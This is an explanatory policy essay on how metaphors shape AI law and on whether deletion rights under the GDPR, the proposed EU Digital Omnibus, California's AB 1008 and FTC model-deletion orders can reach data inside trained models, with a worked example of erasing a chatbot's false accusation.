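Lawyers often decide how to treat something new by comparing it with something familiar, so a picture of how AI works can influence a legal judgment. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 things people have compared AI to, including a brain, a tool, a weapon, a slave and the new electricity. He describes how each comparison draws attention to some risks and remedies and away from others.

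A law that treats AI as a product can borrow existing rules on product safety. But The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarizes Maas's argument that this may divert attention from risks that arise during development. Such a law may also miss harm to fundamental rights that doesn't look like harm to a consumer.

The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers could affect court cases in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a court that compared a chatbot to a search engine might give the company some of this protection, even if the chatbot pointed users to false information, but could hold the company responsible if it saw the chatbot as creating its own content. Someone whom a chatbot had falsely accused might therefore find it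 harder to sue if the judge believed that chatbots look up their answers.

A metaphor doesn't fully determine which policies people support. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people recommended more law enforcement when they read that crime was a "beast", and more measures like those in public health when they read that it was a "virus". But most people in both groups favoured law enforcement, and later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results.

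Maas argues that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But he warns that a metaphor can mislead by attributing features to a technology that it doesn't have, and for some features, whether the technology has them is a matter of fact. In lawsuits against the makers of image generators, artists called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Others replied that the programs are more like an "art inspector", who takes every possible measurement of a picture without keeping it.

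In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because its weights did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, which ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word. The rulings concerned different models and different laws, and both could be right about the facts, since a model may memorise a famous song but not a particular photograph. Lin advises checking whether the output is a near-copy, which a court can do without choosing between the collage and inspector analogies.

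## Laws and orders that promise deletion

Many people in the British survey of chatbot users expected that deleting a chat would also remove it from the model. Companies don't generally offer this, but some laws seem to require it. Since 2018 Europeans have been able to make organisations erase their personal data. California has extended its definition of personal information to AI systems, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy entire models. Citizens who support such a rule and use it may still be wrong about what the company deleted, even after it confirms the deletion.

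### A right written for records

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase personal data about them. They can do this if, for example, the organisation relied on their consent and they withdraw it, or if the organisation no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

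A hotel that receives such a request can find the guest's booking, delete it, and search again to check that it is gone, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. Bogen and colleagues report that machine learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as training data, but this is still disputed. They argue that the article probably does not require deleting a whole model because one person asked, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

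Article 17 is popularly called the "right to be forgotten", but the best-known case about that right led to less than the name suggests. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled on a complaint from a Spanish man because Google searches for his name still returned a 1998 newspaper notice about the sale of his property to pay debts. The court held that Google could be required to remove the link from searches for his name, but the newspaper kept the notice online. Even before chatbots, then, "forgetting" could mean suppressing information in a system's output without deleting it at the source.

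### When a model contains personal data

Article 17 applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights do not, because they hold numerical relations between pieces of words rather than names or addresses. On this view, people's rights cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the model itself.

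Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that it depends on the model. The model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract those data from it, and also very unlikely that a user's questions would produce them, even by accident. Authorities must consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

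A model that forecasts a city's electricity demand from household meter readings might pass this test, but a chatbot that recites a private phone number from its training text would have trouble. The EDPB set no numerical threshold, so authorities have to judge each model from the company's documents, including evidence of how well the model resists attacks. If researchers invented a better attack, a model could stop counting as anonymous without any change to its weights.

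The EDPB also considered models that developers trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, authorities decide case by case whether the developer can lawfully keep using it. Another company that wants to use the model should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. But if the developer makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it. A developer could therefore break the law during training and still keep the model, although authorities can order the deletion of a model when that is proportionate.

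People's beliefs about AI can affect whether training is lawful. Companies often train on personal data without consent by claiming a "legitimate interest", such as developing a chatbot. They must show that they need the data and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. This depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. The European Data Protection Board acknowledges that AI's complexity makes it hard for people to know what to expect, and says authorities may consider whether people know that their data are online.

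Surveys of what users expect could therefore matter in a legal dispute. If few people realised that a company trained on their photographs, the company's case would be weaker. A test based on users' expectations could also work against the public, because as more people assume that companies train on everything, it becomes easier to argue that users expected it.

### Erasure or suppression in the Digital Omnibus

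In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. One change concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which organisations may normally use only in limited circumstances. Text collected from the web almost inevitably contains some of this data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Commission wanted developers to try to avoid collecting it, and to remove what remained unless removal took disproportionate effort.

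*Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May 2026 draft from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, would require a developer that finds sensitive data in a model to erase the data. If erasure is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for instance because it means re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, document its reasons, and show that the protection works. The exception does not cover sensitive data that people type into a chatbot.

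According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, the position that governments agreed on 21 October 2026 offers the same choice between erasure and suppression. This reflects the technology more accurately than a plain right to erasure. But removing data from a large model's weights nearly always requires retraining or some other expensive change, so suppression could become the norm rather than the exception. The exception might also discourage developers from keeping detailed records of their training runs, since those records may make exact deletion easier and so remove their excuse for not doing it.

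The governments also want to write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a basis for developing and running AI. They opposed this as recently as April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. KIberblick says companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own, and that people could object to the use of their data. The Austrian privacy group noyb disagrees, arguing in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would generally prevail and that the safeguards in the text would apply anyway.

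noyb has a point about the right to object, which people already have when a company relies on legitimate interest. That right is also weaker than a simple opt-out, since the person must give reasons related to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states' governments. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. If the final law keeps that definition, the EDPB's test for models should survive too.

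### California's definition

In September 2024, California amended its consumer privacy law through AB 1008 to say that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The change took effect in January 2025. A company can no longer argue that the law doesn't cover personal information merely because it is stored in a model's weights.

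California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the person making the request, and the law excludes much publicly available information. The right may therefore cover what a Californian typed into a chatbot, but not a newspaper article about her in the training text. If she reads about the right, she might expect to be able to remove anything about herself from the chatbot.

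The amendment also leaves unclear what counts as deletion from an AI system, because it doesn't specify whether "system" means the model alone or the model with everything around it. The definition refers to what the system can output, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover information blocked by an effective filter. A court might reply that the weights can still produce the information if someone removes the filter.

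California's other recent change is better suited to records. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. A request can keep information out of future training sets if the broker deletes it before an AI developer buys it.

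### Destroying a whole model

The FTC avoids having to find one person's data in AI models by ordering companies to delete the models. One of its clearest cases concerned Everalbum, a California company whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs.

In 2017 Everalbum added a feature that recognised faces and grouped pictures by the people in them. The FTC said in a complaint announced in January 2021 that the company later told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. In fact it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

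Meanwhile, the company had combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. Users could not have discovered this from the app, and many learned of it from a 2019 NBC News investigation.

Everalbum agreed to a settlement with no fine, which the FTC made final in May 2021. The company had 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, along with any models or algorithms developed even partly from users' biometric information. It had to confirm the deletions in statements sworn under penalty of perjury.

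By then Everalbum had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision. The company said its new face recognition model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever's users. The order therefore took away the models built on those photographs but not the company's business or its engineers' experience. The order relied on sworn statements and did not require outsiders to test the new model, so the public depended on the FTC to find out if the company lied.

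The FTC has used similar orders in other cases. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms built from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete face recognition models after the company wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

These orders do what the public expects of deletion, because a company can delete a model file even though it can't delete one person's data from it. But they punish a company for breaking the law, and individuals can't demand them. They also suit models whose value comes largely from the unlawful data. Destroying a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people because it learned from one diary would be much harder to justify.

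### A request to erase a false accusation

Suppose the councillor from the earlier example lives in the EU. A chatbot says she took bribes, when she had actually reported someone else for taking them. Much the same happened to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, in 2023. A neighbour shows the councillor the chatbot's reply, and she sends the company a screenshot and asks it to correct or erase the statement.

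The company first has to verify her identity, because otherwise anyone could have a politician's record removed by impersonating them. The company then has four places to look.

The accusation is in the company's *logs* because it is part of the neighbour's conversation. The company can search for the councillor's name, delete the replies that accuse her, and keep those conversations out of later training. The search may miss misspellings and find other people with the same name. Deleting the replies also changes the neighbour's records, which the neighbour may want to keep.

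The chatbot may have saved a note about the accusation in the *external memory* it keeps for the neighbour. If the company overlooks this note, the chatbot could repeat the accusation the next time the neighbour asks about local elections, even if the company has repaired the model.

The company can change the *outputs* by adding a filter. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's. Blocking his name prevents the accusation but also hides the fact that he helped expose the bribery. A more precise filter would allow the name and block only the false claim, though it might miss some paraphrases of it.

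The *weights* are the hardest to correct, because there may be nothing to delete. If the model put the accusation together from accurate articles about her and the scandal, retraining without those articles would also remove accurate information. Fine-tuning on correct statements may make the accusation rarer, but only repeated testing would show whether it had.

Her legal claim is also stronger against the outputs than against the weights. The EDPB's test concerns personal data used in training, which may never have included this accusation. But a false statement about an identifiable person is personal data when a chatbot produces it, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

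Companies and campaigners have disagreed about how far such duties go. After Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI let people request the erasure of inaccurate information about them, but said it could not yet correct it. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The claim had stopped appearing after ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and that hiding it from users was not enough.

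Suppose the company deletes the neighbour's conversation and saved note, adds a filter, and tells the councillor, "We have removed this information from our systems." She asks the chatbot about herself ten times and sees no accusation. If she thinks of the chatbot as a database, she will conclude that the company found the false entry and erased it. She will see no reason to check again when the company releases a new model, or to try another app that uses the same model without the filter.

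The company could prevent this misunderstanding by telling her what it deleted and explaining that a filter now blocks the accusation but the model's weights have not changed. It could also ask her to write again if the accusation returns. She could understand this without knowing how the model was trained.

### What unlearning could do for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates other possible uses for machine unlearning, because it requires some AI systems to be accurate, secure and free of serious bias. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) identifies six of these uses. It considers only methods that change a model's parameters, which excludes filters, and it deliberately leaves out the GDPR.

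| Aim under the AI Act | How unlearning could help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Remove mislabelled or outdated examples | Developers have trouble finding all the bad examples |
| Less bias | Remove the examples that cause it | Unlearning can't supply data that were missing |
| Protection of confidential data | Remove data that attackers could extract | Removal can expose other people's data |
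| Protection against data poisoning (planting harmful training examples) | Remove the planted examples | Current methods mostly fail |
| Fewer dangerous outputs | Remove the knowledge behind them | The model can reconstruct it from other data |
| Respect for copyright | Make near-copies less likely | The model can still produce similar works |

Unlearning fits the first aim best. If a hospital's diagnostic model makes mistakes because some of its training scans were mislabeled, removing some of those scans may be enough. A regulator can test whether the diagnoses have improved without anyone having to prove that the scans no longer have any influence.

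Unlearning is a poor remedy when the violation happened during training. European copyright law lets authors opt out of having their works mined for data, except for scientific research. Marino and colleagues assume that a company that ignores an opt-out can't cure the violation by unlearning the book afterwards, though they want lawmakers to clarify this. Similarly, they think developers must meet the AI Act's standards for training data in the dataset itself.

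A regulator would also have trouble checking a company's claim to have removed some data's influence. The formal definition that Marino and colleagues use allows a small difference between the unlearned model and one retrained without the data, set by two numbers, ε and δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, the probability of any outcome can be at most about 10.5% higher with one model than with the other (*e*^0.1 ≈ 1.105). For large models, nobody can measure this difference directly. Simulated attacks are only a partial substitute, because current methods usually fail against new kinds of attack.

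Marino and colleagues still ask lawmakers to endorse unlearning explicitly as a way to comply. That seems reasonable for accuracy, because the result is easy to test. It would be premature for data poisoning, since a company could get credit for using an approved method that did not work. Lawmakers amended the AI Act after the paper appeared, in a separate package that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The package postponed some of the Act's deadlines, which does not solve these technical problems.

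### A misleading promise or a sound aim

Critics of deletion rights can argue that the law reinforces a misconception. People who hear that they have a right to "erasure" may assume that a chatbot can erase their data the way a hotel erases a booking. They might then share more than they otherwise would, or neglect the controls that work before training. In the British survey, far more users had deleted their chat history than had opted out of training, but the survey doesn't show that the law caused this gap. Many people didn't know they could opt out, and some may have deleted chats only to hide them from family members.

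A misleading right to deletion could also weaken demand for better rules. Voters who believe they can withdraw their data from a model at any time have less reason to insist that companies ask permission before training on it. In the case of deletion, this is the strongest reason to think oversight needs an informed public, because a person who asks for erasure after training may have missed the only chance to keep their data out. But voters only need to know that deletion works before training and usually doesn't work afterward.

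Defenders of the law can reply that a right should state what people are entitled to and leave engineers to work out how to provide it. A company doesn't need machine unlearning for data it never trains on. If it waits 90 days before training on any chat, anyone who deletes a chat within that time keeps it out of the weights, provided the company also deletes its copies. A company that asks for consent first, or deletes all chats after a month without training on them, would have even less to unlearn.

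These measures can also make false beliefs less harmful. If a rule kept a company from ever training on chats, believing that deleting a chat also removes it from the model would do no harm, because the model would contain nothing from the chat. Citizens could support such a rule without knowing how training works, as long as an authority checked that the company obeyed it. The Everalbum case shows why someone has to check, since users could not verify the company's promises about face recognition and deletion.

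The defence works less well for people who never used the product. The councillor's name came from news articles, so asking chatbot users for consent or keeping their chats for less time would not have helped her. She wants the chatbot to stop repeating a lie, and output suppression may largely achieve that. She also didn't need a correct theory of training to report the lie, which supports the defenders of folk theories. But suppression would do little for a novelist who objects to any training on her books. The novelist needs a rule that applies before training, or an order to retrain or delete the model.

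Whether the law misleads people depends partly on what it lets companies call deletion. Regulators could require companies to report separately on stored copies, future training, outputs and existing weights, and forbid them from saying they have "removed" information when they have only added a filter. These rules would matter more under the Digital Omnibus, which would let developers suppress some sensitive data that they can't reasonably erase. If a company reports both erasure and suppression as "deleted", the person who made the request can't tell which one happened.
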